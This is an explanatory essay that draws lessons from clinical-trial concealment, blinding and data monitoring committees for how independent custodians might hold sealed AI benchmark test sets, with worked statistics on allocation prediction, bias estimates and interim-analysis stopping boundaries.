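# Independent Custodians for Sealed AI Test Sets: Lessons from Clinical Trials

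## How trials and AI evaluations keep information from interested parties

A sealed test set is a collection of evaluation questions and answers withheld from the public and from developers, the companies that build the AI models under test. It is kept sealed because a model can score well on questions it has encountered before without being good at the underlying task. The set's custodian holds it and controls who sees it. There is no settled rule about who the custodian should be or when it may use, share or publish the questions.

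Clinical trials faced this problem before AI evaluations did. The company that pays for a drug trial wants a particular answer, and often the doctors who run it do too. Since at least the early 1960s, committees of outsiders have reviewed the results of some trials while the trials were under way, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's advice to those responsible for trials, *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006). Trials also often leave the treatment codes with people who gain nothing from knowing them. Whether these arrangements can guide the custody of AI tests depends on what each one is for.

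### Concealment before assignment, blinding after it

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign people with the same condition to receive either the new treatment or a comparison, which may be an older treatment or a placebo. With enough patients, the two groups will be roughly similar in age, severity and everything else, including factors nobody measured. If the groups then fare differently, the treatment is the most likely explanation.

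Random assignment doesn't produce comparable groups if someone interferes with it. Suppose a doctor believes in the new drug and knows that the next patient to join will get it. She can save that place for someone she expects to do well, or tell a frail patient to come back next week. The groups will then differ from the first day, even if the list of assignments is random. Allocation concealment prevents this by hiding the next treatment assignment from those who enrol patients until the patient is irrevocably in the trial. A central computer or telephone service can do this by giving out an assignment only after registering the patient. A cheaper method is a stack of numbered, opaque, sealed containers that staff open in order.

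Blinding begins after assignment, when concealment ends, and keeps patients, clinicians or analysts from knowing who received which treatment. A patient who knows he is on the placebo may report more pain, and a doctor who knows it may treat him differently. Blinding is not always possible, since a surgeon knows which operation she is performing. Someone else can still keep the next assignment from her until the patient has enrolled, so a trial can have perfect concealment without any blinding.

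*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version of a 30-item checklist that many medical journals endorse for reports of trials. Four consecutive items on secrecy call for reports to state who generated the random sequence and how, what mechanism concealed it, whether the staff who enrolled and assigned patients had access to it, and who was blinded after assignment. The item on staff access is purely about custody. Even a random sequence in opaque envelopes does not conceal assignments if the recruiting nurse has a copy of the list. The checklist covers only reporting, and Hopewell and colleagues warn against using it to grade a trial's quality. A team whose recruiters could read the list satisfies the item on access by reporting that they could.

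### Who holds what while a trial runs

In a blinded trial of a heart drug, for example, patients get identical-looking pills in numbered bottles. A central service holds the allocation list. The hospitals can't read it, and neither can the project team at the sponsor, the company or body that pays for the trial and is responsible for it.

If a patient collapses during a trial and the treating doctor cannot choose the right treatment without knowing what the patient has been taking, the doctor can break the treatment code for that patient alone. This is a small case of unblinding, which means revealing treatment assignments, or results compared by treatment, to someone who was blinded. The doctor learns almost nothing about whether the drug works from one patient's assignment. FDA still recommends promptly telling the trial's outside monitors about such cases, so that they can judge how the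 disclosure affects the trial's overall blinding.

Long before the last patient finishes a trial, there may be enough data to show that the drug is saving people or killing them. An interim analysis checks the results for this before the trial is complete. Whoever does it must match outcomes to treatment codes, and then knows more about the drug's effects than anyone else in the trial. In 2006, FDA judged the data safest with a statistical group that has no other part in the trial and no financial tie to the sponsor.

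This independent statistician usually writes a report in two parts. The open part, which the sponsor may read, gives figures for the whole trial, such as recruitment, dropouts and late paperwork. The closed part compares outcomes by treatment group. A common precaution is to label the groups A and B in the printed copy and send the key separately, so that a lost report reveals less. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft revision of the older guidance, still counts any data split by group as unblinded, even if the reader can't tell which group is which.

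The trial's own statistician knows the study best, but anyone in that role who also took on this job would sit in meetings about enlarging the trial or changing its entry criteria while knowing which option favours the drug. FDA reasoned that this knowledge would inevitably influence the statistician's opinions, and that even a statistician who said nothing might reveal something by their manner. It also conceded that the combined role had mostly worked well, and that an outside statistician paid by the sponsor feels some pressure too. The case for separation therefore rests on the infrequent occasions when someone wants to change a trial midway, rather than on a record of serious failures.

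The closed report goes to the data monitoring committee, a group outside the trial team that sees unblinded interim results and advises whether to continue, change or stop the trial. RECOVERY, the large British trial of Covid-19 treatments, had such a committee. A committee can have as few as three members. Most members are clinicians in the relevant field, and at least one is a statistician. A written charter specifies in advance who may see what.

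FDA disagreed with people who argued that the committee, too, should see only groups A and B. Side effects can reveal which group is on the drug, so the harms would need a different code from the benefits, and the committee could then no longer weigh one against the other. The committee also has to know which way a trend runs, because a trend towards harm can justify stopping the trial on weaker evidence than a trend towards benefit would need.

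The committee sends the sponsor a recommendation, usually to continue the trial as designed, in which case the written report may be a single sentence. If the committee recommends a change, it should share only the minimum data the sponsor needs to decide. The sponsor makes the final decision, even on whether to stop the trial. The sponsor also generally picks and pays the committee's members, which is why FDA called independence a matter of degree and wrote that committees are rarely, if ever, entirely independent. Under this arrangement, though, no one who knows how the trial is going can change it alone.

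### Why sponsors should not see interim comparisons

FDA's main argument in 2006 for keeping interim results from sponsors applies to honest companies as well as dishonest ones. Trials last for years, and in that time a rival drug may come to market, a better diagnostic test may appear, or too few patients may enroll. The sponsor may then have a good reason to drop a subgroup of patients or change the endpoint, the outcome used to judge the treatment. But if it has already seen how the drug is doing in that subgroup, nobody, including the sponsor, can tell how far that knowledge influenced the choice, and statisticians can neither measure the resulting bias nor correct for it. A sponsor that has not seen the interim results can still make such changes without introducing this bias.

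Another reason to keep interim results from the sponsor is that they can spread, and doctors who hear that the drug is working may recruit different patients or watch them differently. Outsiders also find the final result more credible if the sponsor had not seen interim results. In 2006 FDA also mentioned securities law, since a company that knows its trial is succeeding holds information that could move its share price. In its 2024 draft, FDA replaced securities issues with "conflict of interest". It also called independence from the sponsor "critical", where in 2006 it had called it desirable.

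When a sponsor asks to change a trial midway because of news from outside the trial, the FDA staff who assess the request also generally stay blinded to the interim results.

Sponsors still want to see interim results, for instance to decide whether to build a factory. FDA advised against this but described how to limit the damage if the need is compelling. The sponsor should work out the least it needs to know and submit written questions, preferably ones that can be answered yes or no. It should accept only written replies and restrict them to employees who need them and who then take no further part in managing the trial. The eventual study report should disclose the access. This list may be more useful than the committee itself to someone drafting rules for an AI custodian, because it explains how to release some information without releasing everything.

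### When a trial needs a committee

Most clinical trials have no data monitoring committee, and FDA has not asked for one in most of them. A committee costs money and makes a trial more complicated to run. FDA's 2006 guidance generally recommends one for controlled trials that compare rates of death or serious illness.

Whether a trial should have a committee depends first on the risk to participants. A committee makes sense if an interim result might ethically oblige everyone to stop, if there is reason to suspect serious toxicity, if the patients are children or otherwise fragile, or if the trial is large, long and spread over many hospitals. The second consideration is practicality, because a trial that finishes in a few weeks may be over before a committee can do anything useful. A short trial of a headache pill would not need a committee on grounds of risk, and would probably finish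 too soon for one to help. The third consideration is the trial's validity. If only outsiders have seen the comparison, the organisers can respond to news from elsewhere without anyone suspecting that they were responding to their own results.

FDA strengthened the advice in its 2024 draft, which "strongly recommends" a committee whenever participants are at risk of death or serious illness. The draft also describes how the use of committees has spread since 2006 to rare diseases, modest-sized trials and some early ones. Federal regulations require a committee only for emergency research in which an ethics board has waived the need for every patient's consent.

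As of July 2026, FDA's web page described the draft as neither final nor in effect, and FDA still listed the 2006 version as final. The 2006 version therefore remains the agency's current advice, but it is only advice, since "should" in an FDA guidance means a recommendation. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US public funder of medical research, is separately revising its monitoring rules. According to CITI Program's *Draft Update to Data and Safety Monitoring Policy*, NIH proposed in November 2026 to extend these rules from clinical trials to all the clinical research it supports, with oversight in proportion to each study's risk. Comments are open until January 6, 2027.

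Industry mostly commented on peripheral points in the FDA draft. *Industry advises practical fixes for new FDA guidance on data monitoring committees* (Hayes, 2024) reports that PhRMA, the American drug makers' association, said an independent statistician may be unnecessary in early trials, because these are exploratory and the sponsor's team has to see the data throughout. This is hard to dispute, and FDA had taken much the same view of early trials in 2006.

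Every extra look at a comparison raises the risk of a false success, so a trial that might stop early for benefit sets stricter thresholds in advance. PhRMA also wanted FDA to confirm that a committee's routine weighing of benefits against risks does not count as such a look.

AdvaMed, the device makers' association, objected to a passage in FDA's draft that would keep reviewers of unblinded safety data from seeing whether the treatment works, and said FDA had not explained it. The drug company Regeneron said the passage was inconsistent with the rest of the draft. These objections are reasonable. FDA seems to have had separate safety teams in mind, but the passage also mentions monitoring committees, and FDA insists elsewhere in the draft that a committee needs both safety and effectiveness data to weigh harm against benefit.

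In the broadest complaint, PhRMA told FDA that there are too few qualified experts to staff all these committees under strict conflict-of-interest rules. Samsung Bioepis, a Korean drug maker, made a similar argument about rare diseases and suggested that people with conflicts could sometimes disclose them instead of being excluded. FDA had already partly conceded the point, warning in both documents that too narrow a definition of independence rules out the most knowledgeable researchers. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, a patients' charity, was concerned that the draft had dropped the older guidance's provision for patient representatives. In the comments Hayes quotes, no one objects to the central rule that the sponsor of a large late-stage trial should not see the interim comparison.

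### What an AI benchmark consists of

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them. Different people can hold its three components: the questions, the answer key and the scoring code. The questions go to the model, but the answer key never has to leave the custodian. The scoring code compares the model's answers with the key or, if the task is to write software, runs the model's code and checks whether it works.

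Benchmark builders often seal some questions and publish the rest so that developers can see the format and sort out trivial problems. A held-out subset is slightly different, being the part of a test set withheld from a party that can see the rest. If a company has 900 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions, the other 100 are held out from that company, even if others have read them.

AI test sets are kept secret to prevent contamination, the presence of test questions or answers, or close copies, in a model's training data. Contamination can happen without cheating, because developers train language models on large portions of the internet, where somebody may have posted the questions. A correct answer may then show only that the model has seen the question before. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give an example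 of how hard it is to tell. In an early demonstration, OpenAI's GPT-4 drew a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams from typed commands. The drawing looked impressive, but a popular question-and-answer site has a thread of animals drawn in TikZ, which the model may have trained on. Finding out would require inspecting the training data, which developers have commercial and legal reasons to keep private.

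Bucknall and colleagues add that an evaluator may also want to hide the scoring method, because a developer that knows exactly what earns points can build a model to earn them. Trial investigators, by contrast, are supposed to fix the outcomes and analysis in advance and tell readers where to find the plan. They hide the treatment assignments and interim results. An AI custodian who keeps the scoring code secret prevents outsiders from checking that the scoring was fair, a check that trials allow.

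### Why testing a closed model exposes the questions

A sealed question is easy to protect until an evaluator uses it to test a closed model, one whose weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model) stay on the developer's own servers. The evaluator sends the question through an API, an interface that lets outside programs send the model text and get text back. Encryption protects the question in transit, but the developer's server has to decrypt it so that the model can answer it. The developer can then keep a plain-text copy.

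Withholding the answer key gives the evaluator little protection, because a developer that has the questions can pay experts to solve them. A contract can forbid the developer from logging the questions, but the evaluator has no ordinary way to check that it has complied.

Open-weight models avoid this difficulty because the evaluator can download the model and run the test on its own machine. Owners of closed models will not usually hand over weights that cost tens of millions of dollars to train. Each side therefore needs something the other has, which Bucknall and colleagues call a mutual privacy problem. Let $P_M$ be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private and $R_E$ the information that the evaluator requires from the owner. Let $P_E$ and $R_M$ be the same two things with the parties swapped. There is a privacy problem if either $P_M \cap R_E$ or $P_E \cap R_M$ is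 non-empty, and a mutual one if both are. In a benchmark run, the questions are in both $P_E$ and $R_M$, because the evaluator wants to keep them private but the owner's server must receive them to run the test. The weights are in $P_M$, and they are also in $R_E$ if the evaluator wants to run the test on its own machine.

The evaluator also cannot easily confirm which model has answered, so a developer could submit one version for testing and sell another, as if a drug company tested one pill and shipped a different one.

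According to Bucknall and colleagues, work on access to closed models has concentrated on the developer's security and seldom considered the evaluator's. They are concerned about what a developer could do with questions that pass through its servers, though they do not accuse any company of misusing them. A custodian who cannot check for misuse still has to plan for it. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, did this by testing OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and keeping the fully held-out set off the developer's servers. Another option is a secure enclave, a hardware-protected computing environment whose contents the machine's operator cannot read and whose software outsiders can check.

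### Matching the roles

The table pairs each role in a trial with its nearest equivalent in an AI evaluation. The right-hand half shows how evaluators would divide the roles if they followed the medical pattern. In practice, one organisation may fill several roles, and there may be no outside panel.

| Role in a trial | What that role sees | Nearest role in an AI evaluation | What that role would see |
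|---|---|---|---|
| Keeper of the allocation list | Every treatment assignment | Custodian of the sealed test set | Questions, answer key and scoring code |
| Staff who enrol patients | No assignment until the patient is irrevocably in | Developer's training team | No questions before training ends |
| Doctor who breaks a code in an emergency | One patient's treatment | Reviewer of a disputed question | That question and its answer |
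| Independent statistician | Outcomes by treatment group | Evaluator who runs the test | The model's answers and their marks |
| Data monitoring committee | Unblinded interim results | Outside panel that advises on using or opening the set | Scores, and any signs of a leak |
| Sponsor | A recommendation during the trial, the results after it | Developer's management | The final score, without the questions |

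An AI developer both prepares the model for the test and wants a good result. The sponsor of a large drug trial also wants a good result, but it does not usually enrol the patients itself. The developer's access to the test questions is therefore more dangerous than a sponsor's access to an allocation list.

The comparison with clinical trials is limited because test sets are reused. An allocation list serves a single trial, and once the trial ends, the investigators break the blind and the list no longer needs to be secret. A test set is used on model after model, perhaps for years, and every run on a developer's server may expose it further. Scores also reveal information, even if the questions never leak. A developer that can submit many versions and keep the best will eventually get a flattering result by luck, just as repeated looks at the data can mislead investigators in a trial. Because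 a test set has no natural end, someone has to decide when to stop using it and open it.

The other difference is that a benchmark has no participants who could be harmed if a custodian takes another month to compare two models. Committees review trial results early because patients may be coming to harm, and FDA called participants' safety a fundamental reason to have a committee. By the agency's criteria, a benchmark run looks more like the headache pill trial than the heart drug trial. A run could still reveal a danger to the public partway through, for example if a model proved able to help with a serious crime, and the evaluator might then have to warn someone at once. The evaluator would need to share the result, but the questions can stay sealed.

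## Sealed envelopes and central allocation in a surgical trial

In the mid-1990s, a trial of a new hernia operation in the UK and Ireland changed who held its treatment assignments. For the first 327 patients, the hospitals kept the assignments in sealed envelopes. For the next 327, surgeons had to telephone the trial's coordinating office to get them. The change allows a rough before-and-after comparison of custody across 654 patients, 28 clinicians and 23 centres. Kennedy, Torgerson and colleagues published that comparison some twenty years later in *Subversion of allocation concealment in a randomised controlled trial* (2017). Such accounts are rare because investigators don't like to describe how their own randomisation failed.

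### From envelopes to a telephone line

Under the first system, the trial team made a separate random list for each clinician who joined, printed the assignments on cards and sealed them in numbered envelopes. A computer built each list from pairs of blocks. It filled the first block at random and repeated the sequence in the second with the two treatments swapped, so that each pair had equal numbers of both. The block size varied randomly among 5, 10 and 15 to stop clinicians from anticipating the next card. After enrolling a patient, the clinician was supposed to open the next envelope and send the office a form with the envelope's number and the patient's details.

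Someone who knew about the swapping could perhaps have predicted part of a list, but looking in the envelopes was easier. Kennedy and colleagues blame the concealment rather than how the computer generated the sequence.

Under the second system, the clinician rang a toll-free number and described the patient. Staff entered the details in a database, which only then produced an assignment, so the hospital no longer had a stack of cards to look through. The database used minimisation, which picks each assignment to keep the groups similar on chosen characteristics. In this trial, these were age (in three bands), sex and three features of the hernia.

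The new custodian was still part of the trial. What mattered was that the office staff did not choose which patients to enrol.

### Why age gave the problem away

The new operation was likely to need a longer general anaesthetic, so it seemed less suitable for older, frailer patients. A surgeon who believed this and could see the next card had a reason to steer younger patients towards the new operation and older ones towards the control. Age was therefore the right thing to check, and the table shows the median ages.

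| Recruited by | Envelopes: new operation | Envelopes: control | Telephone: new operation | Telephone: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clinicians | 59 | 63 | 59 | 57 |
| Clinician 1 | 62 | 61 | 57 | 57 |
| Clinician 2 | 43 | 52 | 60 | 51 |
| Clinician 3 | 57 | 72 | 61 | 70 |
| Clinician 4 | 33 | 69 | 63 | 65 |
| Clinician 5 | 47 | 72 | 57 | 62 |
| Everyone else | 64 | 59 | 59 | 56 |

Under the envelopes, the overall age gap between the two groups was only four years, though chance would rarely produce even that (p < 0.01). The gaps were much larger among the patients of clinicians 3, 4 and 5, who recruited 97 of the 327 patients. They were 15, 36 and 25 years, respectively (p < 0.01, p < 0.001 and p = 0.03). The middle half of clinician 4's patients were aged 25 to 41 in one group and 51 to 74 in the other. Under the telephone system, the overall age difference was well within what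 chance would produce (p = 0.37).

Statisticians usually advise against testing whether randomised groups differ at the start, because in a properly randomised trial any difference is due to chance. The test makes sense here because the question was whether the randomisation had been proper. But it detects only heavy tampering, and only on something the trial recorded. It would have missed a surgeon who selected on general fitness among patients of the same age.

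The investigators also used the forms to plot the order in which patients joined against their envelope numbers, which should give a straight line if the envelopes were used in order. One surgeon never used envelopes 3, 11 and 16, and patients 15 to 20 received numbers 14, 18, 20, 24, 22 and 23. The obvious explanation is that somebody opened an envelope, disliked the card and took another.

Kennedy and colleagues are more cautious about the envelopes used out of order. This happened five times, and only twice did the skipped card name a different treatment from the card used. Using every envelope in order wouldn't have ruled out cheating either, since a surgeon can hold an envelope up to a light and then decide which patient to book next. The patients' ages are better evidence that something went wrong, though the envelope numbers suggest one way it was done.

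The final analysis left out the three clinicians' results. The clinicians were not necessarily dishonest. Kennedy and colleagues attributed much of this kind of corruption to well-intentioned ingenuity, and a surgeon who spared a frail patient a long anaesthetic may have considered it good care. The FDA's argument for keeping interim results from sponsors also covered people who mean well.

### What changed along with the custodian

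The trial did not randomise clinicians to envelopes or telephone. It used envelopes first, during the start-up phase, and the mix of recruiters then changed. Clinicians outside the five big early recruiters enrolled 64 patients with envelopes and 171 by telephone. Clinician 3 enrolled 43 patients with envelopes but only 4 by telephone, too few to show whether anything had improved. Clinicians 4 and 5 are more informative because they recruited about as many patients as before. Their age gaps shrank to two and five years.

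Even that evidence is weaker than it looks, because the method of allocation changed at the same time as its custodian. The database balanced the groups on age, which partly explains why their ages were similar. If a surgeon had found a way to steer frail patients into one group under the new system, the ages might still have been similar.

The trial is therefore strong evidence that the envelopes failed, but only modest evidence that telephone allocation solved the problem. The better argument for telephone allocation is that the clinician had to commit to enrolling a patient before the assignment existed.

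### When recruiters can predict a central list

A central service can also fail. *Allocation concealment in randomised controlled trials* (Clark, Fairhurst and Torgerson, 2016) describes a trial of rehabilitation after hip fracture that used telephone randomisation in blocks of six. Partway through, recruiters worked out the block size and could predict assignments, which ruined the trial. Kennedy and colleagues also say this failure was probably due to a predictable sequence of blocks.

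In a block of four, two patients get treatment A and two get treatment B, so there are six possible orders: AABB, ABAB, ABBA, BAAB, BABA and BBAA. If the trial is unblinded, the recruiter learns each assignment after making it and can keep a tally. The recruiter can then always work out the fourth assignment in advance, and can also work out the third when the first two are the same, which happens a third of the time.

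A recruiter doesn't even need to know the block size. It is enough to guess whichever treatment is behind, and to toss a coin when they are level. In blocks of four, that guess is right half the time for the first patient, two-thirds of the time for the second and third, and always for the fourth:

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{1}{2}+\frac{2}{3}+\frac{2}{3}+1\right)=\frac{17}{24}\approx 71\%$$

The same rule is right 75% of the time with blocks of two, 68% with blocks of six and 67% with blocks of eight. With simple randomisation, where each patient is assigned by a separate coin toss, it is right half the time. Some trials mix blocks of two with blocks of four to make the sequence harder to guess, but this makes it slightly easier. The rule requires the recruiter to see every assignment in a block, as happens when each hospital or surgeon has a separate list.

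Kennedy and colleagues cite a survey in which 16% of clinicians who had recruited for trials admitted keeping a log of past assignments to help them predict the next. In a trial of extra oxygen for premature babies with an eye disease, recruitment at some centres fell after a baby was assigned the oxygen. Although nobody had leaked anything to them, clinicians expected the next baby to be a control and held back those they thought needed treatment.

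In *A review found small variable blocking schemes may not protect against selection*, Clark, Burke and colleagues looked for signs of selection bias in 179 unblinded trials published in four leading journals between 2001 and 2020. They measured whether age gaps between treatment groups varied across trials more than chance would explain. The share of variation not explained by chance ($I^2$) was 62% in the 14 trials with fixed blocks of four (p = 0.001). It was 40% in the 13 trials with mixed block sizes that included two, although this result could be due to chance (p = 0.07). It was zero in trials that used only larger blocks and in the eight with simple randomisation.

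This evidence is suggestive at best, because the groups of trials are small and selectively dropping patients after randomisation could produce the same pattern. Trials that ran separate blocks at each centre, where allocations should be easiest to predict, showed no clear excess, but there were few such trials.

There is a small dispute about whether to call an assignment concealed if recruiters can guess it. Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015), in *Risk of selection bias in randomised trials*, wrote about trials with adequate concealment in which recruiters can still guess the next assignment. A published reply, *Risk of selection bias in randomized trials: further insight*, called this a misunderstanding, since a predictable assignment is at best partly concealed. The reply seems right, at least for anyone designing a system of custody, because a correct prediction is as useful to a recruiter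 as a stolen copy of the allocation list.

The custodian therefore has to guard both the list and the rule that generates it. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion to CONSORT for trial protocols, advises putting details such as block size in a document separate from the protocol, because staff who read them could work out future assignments. CONSORT calls for the block size in the published report, when knowing it can no longer do harm.

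### How far weak concealment distorts results

One bad trial doesn't show how much weak concealment matters in general. To find out, researchers collect many meta-analyses, each of which pools trials of a similar treatment, and compare the trials that had a safeguard with those that lacked it. The usual measure is a ratio of odds ratios:

$$\text{ROR}=\frac{\text{odds ratio in trials without the safeguard}}{\text{odds ratio in trials with it}}$$

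An odds ratio below 1 means that the treatment lowered the odds of a bad outcome. A ratio of odds ratios below 1 means that treatments looked better in trials without the safeguard than in trials with it. For example, if a drug's odds ratio is 0.80 in well-concealed trials, a ratio of 0.69 implies an odds ratio of about 0.55 in poorly concealed trials.

Early estimates of the bias from poor concealment were large. *Empirical evidence of bias* (Schulz, Chalmers and colleagues, 1995) examined 250 trials from 33 meta-analyses in pregnancy and childbirth. Odds ratios were exaggerated by 41% in trials with inadequate concealment (a ratio of odds ratios of about 0.59) and by 30% in trials with unclear concealment (p < 0.001). Trials that were not double-blind exaggerated them by 17% (p = 0.01).

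*Empirical evidence of bias in treatment effect estimates in controlled trials* (Wood, Egger and colleagues, 2008) combined three such collections, with 146 meta-analyses and 1,346 trials. It found most of the distortion in subjective outcomes, which depend on someone's judgement, and little in objective ones such as death. This is not a fully independent check, because Schulz was a co-author and had worked on one of the collections.

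Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, then tried to separate the kinds of blinding. Their study, MetaBLIND, covered 142 meta-analyses and 1,153 trials, and they wrote to some of the trials' authors when a report didn't make clear who was blinded. The table shows their ratios beside the earlier ones, with 95% intervals. The MetaBLIND blinding figures in the table are for the people who assessed the outcomes.

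| Missing safeguard and type of outcome | Wood and colleagues | Moustgaard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment, subjective | 0.69 (0.59 to 0.82) | 0.88 (0.76 to 1.02) |
| Concealment, objective | 0.91 (0.80 to 1.03) | no estimate |
| Blinding, subjective | 0.75 (0.61 to 0.93) | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |
| Blinding, objective | 1.01 (0.92 to 1.10) | 0.94 (0.61 to 1.26) |

MetaBLIND found no average effect of blinding anyone. The ratio was 0.91 (0.61 to 1.34) for patients who reported their own outcomes and 1.01 (0.84 to 1.19) for care staff whose decisions, such as whether to readmit a patient, were the outcome. Adjusting for concealment, dropout or trial size made no material difference. The result surprised Moustgaard and colleagues, who still recommend blinding.

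A null result with intervals this wide doesn't show that blinding is useless. The interval for patients includes a larger bias than Wood and colleagues found. Comparisons within single trials also suggest that blinding matters. In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues reviewed trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcome. When the outcome was subjective, the unblinded assessors exaggerated odds ratios by 36% on average. This design largely rules out other differences between blinded and unblinded trials as an explanation, but few trials use it and they may not be typical. For side effects, *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* (2024) reports a ratio of 0.68 (0.53 to 0.88) where participants weren't blinded, so those trials made drugs look safer.

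Some of the apparent effect of poor concealment may come from missing blinding or general carelessness. Tampering with assignments happens before anyone measures an outcome, so in theory it should distort deaths as much as pain scores. But Wood and colleagues found a much larger effect for subjective outcomes, which Moustgaard and colleagues treat as a warning about the method. Faults also tend to occur together. In MetaBLIND, trials with blinded assessors had three times the odds of adequate concealment (3.0, 2.2 to 4.0).

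These studies may also understate the problem, because the hernia trial's first phase could have passed as well concealed by their standards. Cochrane, whose reviews supply much of this evidence, has counted numbered, opaque, sealed envelopes as low-risk, and MetaBLIND relied on Cochrane reviewers' ratings of concealment. *What is the influence of randomisation sequence generation and allocation concealment* (Armijo-Olivo, Saltaji and colleagues, 2015), a study of physical therapy trials, likewise grouped such envelopes with central allocation. It found a difference in effect size of 0.12 standard deviations (−0.06 to 0.30) between that group and the other trials, rising to 0.14 (0.02 to 0.26) when combined with an earlier study of osteoarthritis. None of these figures directly compares a seal held locally with a list held elsewhere.

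A reasonable guess is that poor concealment exaggerates treatment effects by around 10% on average, but the true figure could be close to zero or considerably higher. *Trial-level characteristics associate with treatment effect estimates*, a 2022 review of 80 such studies, reports similarly mixed results. Poor concealment was associated with significantly larger effects in 11 of 18 analyses of yes-or-no outcomes but only 1 of 6 analyses of outcomes on a scale. Averages are also of limited use to a custodian, who has to plan for the trial in which three of the five main recruiters are choosing their patients.

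### What carries over to a sealed test set

A developer who keeps a sealed test set on its own machines has to be trusted not to look at it, just as a surgeon who keeps sealed envelopes in the office has to be trusted not to open them. The hernia trial supports keeping the record with people who don't do the selecting, and making the interested party commit first. In an AI test, the developer would fix the version of the model before the custodian releases any questions. The developer may also be harder to catch than the surgeon was, because copying a file of questions leaves the original intact, while skipping envelopes left gaps in the numbering.

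Giving the questions to an independent custodian does not help much if developers can guess them. If the custodian writes each new round to the same template, the questions become predictable, much like allocations in the hip-fracture trial's blocks of six. A developer could train its model on questions that follow the template and raise its scores without anyone having opened the test set.

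## Interim results kept secret in RECOVERY and leaked in LIGHT

The hernia surgeons interfered before treatment began, but people can also interfere later, once they see which treatment is ahead. RECOVERY tested treatments for Covid-19, and LIGHT tested whether the obesity drug Contrave harms the heart. In both, a data monitoring committee looked at the results while the trial was still running. RECOVERY's committee kept the comparison of deaths to itself until it judged a question settled, even when the British regulator asked for it. LIGHT's committee gave its first results to the drug's maker under a confidentiality agreement, and within months more than 100 people knew them.

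### Why extra looks produce false successes

Suppose a drug does nothing. If researchers compare the groups once, at the end of the trial, and count any p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference, they will be wrong 5% of the time. If they compare the groups after each fifth of the data comes in and stop at the first p-value below 0.05, they have five chances to make that mistake. Course notes from the University of Washington (2023) give the resulting false-positive rates.

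| Number of looks | Equally spaced looks | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.3% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 10.7% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 19.3% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 64.2% |

The worst case is a set of looks that share almost no data, such as one after 10 patients and another after 10,000. The tests are then nearly independent, and the chance of at least one false positive in $k$ looks is

$$1-(1-0.05)^k$$

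For five looks this gives 22.6%. The false-positive rate is lower when the looks are equally spaced, because each one includes all the data from earlier looks. Four-fifths of the data at the fifth look were already there at the fourth, so the two tests usually agree. But the rate keeps rising with more looks, and someone who keeps testing indefinitely will eventually get a significant result for a useless drug.

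The extra errors come from being free to stop the trial when the results happen to look good, not from looking at the data. Early estimates also vary more than later ones because they are based on fewer patients. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* gives this as another reason not to stop a trial just because an early p-value is below 0.05.

### How a stopping boundary works

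A stopping boundary sets a stricter threshold for each early look to keep the false-positive rate over the whole trial at about 5%. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* gives the p-values that three common boundaries require in a trial with five looks.

| Look | O'Brien–Fleming | Pocock | Haybittle–Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000005 | 0.0158 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.0013 | 0.0158 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.0085 | 0.0158 | 0.001 |
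| 4 | 0.0228 | 0.0158 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.0417 | 0.0158 | 0.05 |

The O'Brien–Fleming numbers look arbitrary but follow from a simple rule. Let $Z_k$ be the difference between the groups at look $k$, divided by its standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves it. A single test at the 5% level requires $Z$ to be at least 1.96 in either direction. With $K$ equally spaced looks, O'Brien–Fleming requires

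$$|Z_k|\ge C\sqrt{K/k}$$

where $C$ is about 2.04 for five looks. Now suppose the outcome is a count of heart attacks, in a trial that will end after $E$ of them. If the groups are of equal size and heart attacks are uncommon, $Z_k$ is roughly the lead $D_k$ (the number of heart attacks in one group minus the number in the other) divided by the square root of the total so far, $kE/K$. Substituting this into the rule gives

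$$|D_k|\ge C\sqrt{E}$$

The required difference in heart attacks between the two groups is the same whenever the committee looks. In a trial planned to run to 400 heart attacks, that difference is about 41. At the end, a split of 221 to 179 would be enough. After only 80 heart attacks, the split would have to be about 61 to 19, which almost never happens by chance.

This protection requires few extra participants. In simulations from *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, adding one O'Brien–Fleming interim look raised the maximum trial size from 500 people per group to between 502 and 519. Pocock's boundary makes it easier to stop early, but a trial that runs to the end then needs a p-value below 0.0158, so a final p-value of 0.03 counts as a failure. Haybittle–Peto keeps the final threshold at 0.05 but controls the overall error rate only approximately.

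Researchers have to choose the boundary before they see any results. The dates of the looks can change if the plan includes a spending function, which states how much of the 5% the committee may have used once a given share of the data is in. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* describes this as the usual arrangement. Hopewell and colleagues explain that, under the CONSORT checklist, trial reports should describe any interim analyses and stopping guidelines.

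### What RECOVERY's committee saw

RECOVERY's investigators began drafting their protocol on 9 March 2020 and randomised the first patient ten days later. The monitoring committee first met on 31 March, and its members later described their work in *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial* (Sandercock, Darbyshire and colleagues, 2022). In two years they oversaw 14 treatments in adults and more than 45,000 patients.

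RECOVERY was an open trial, so doctors and patients knew who was getting which treatment. The national comparison of the treatments was kept secret, and a doctor with a handful of trial patients couldn't tell from them whether a drug was saving one life in thirty across the country.

For each treatment, the committee received a few pages showing recruitment over time, the patients' characteristics, the treatments they had actually received, survival curves for the first 28 days and a table of the treatment's effect on every planned outcome. Later reports added subgroup analyses and pooled RECOVERY's interim results with those of other trials. The trial appointed two statisticians as non-voting members of the committee, partly in case one caught Covid. They programmed the analyses separately and compared their results before each meeting.

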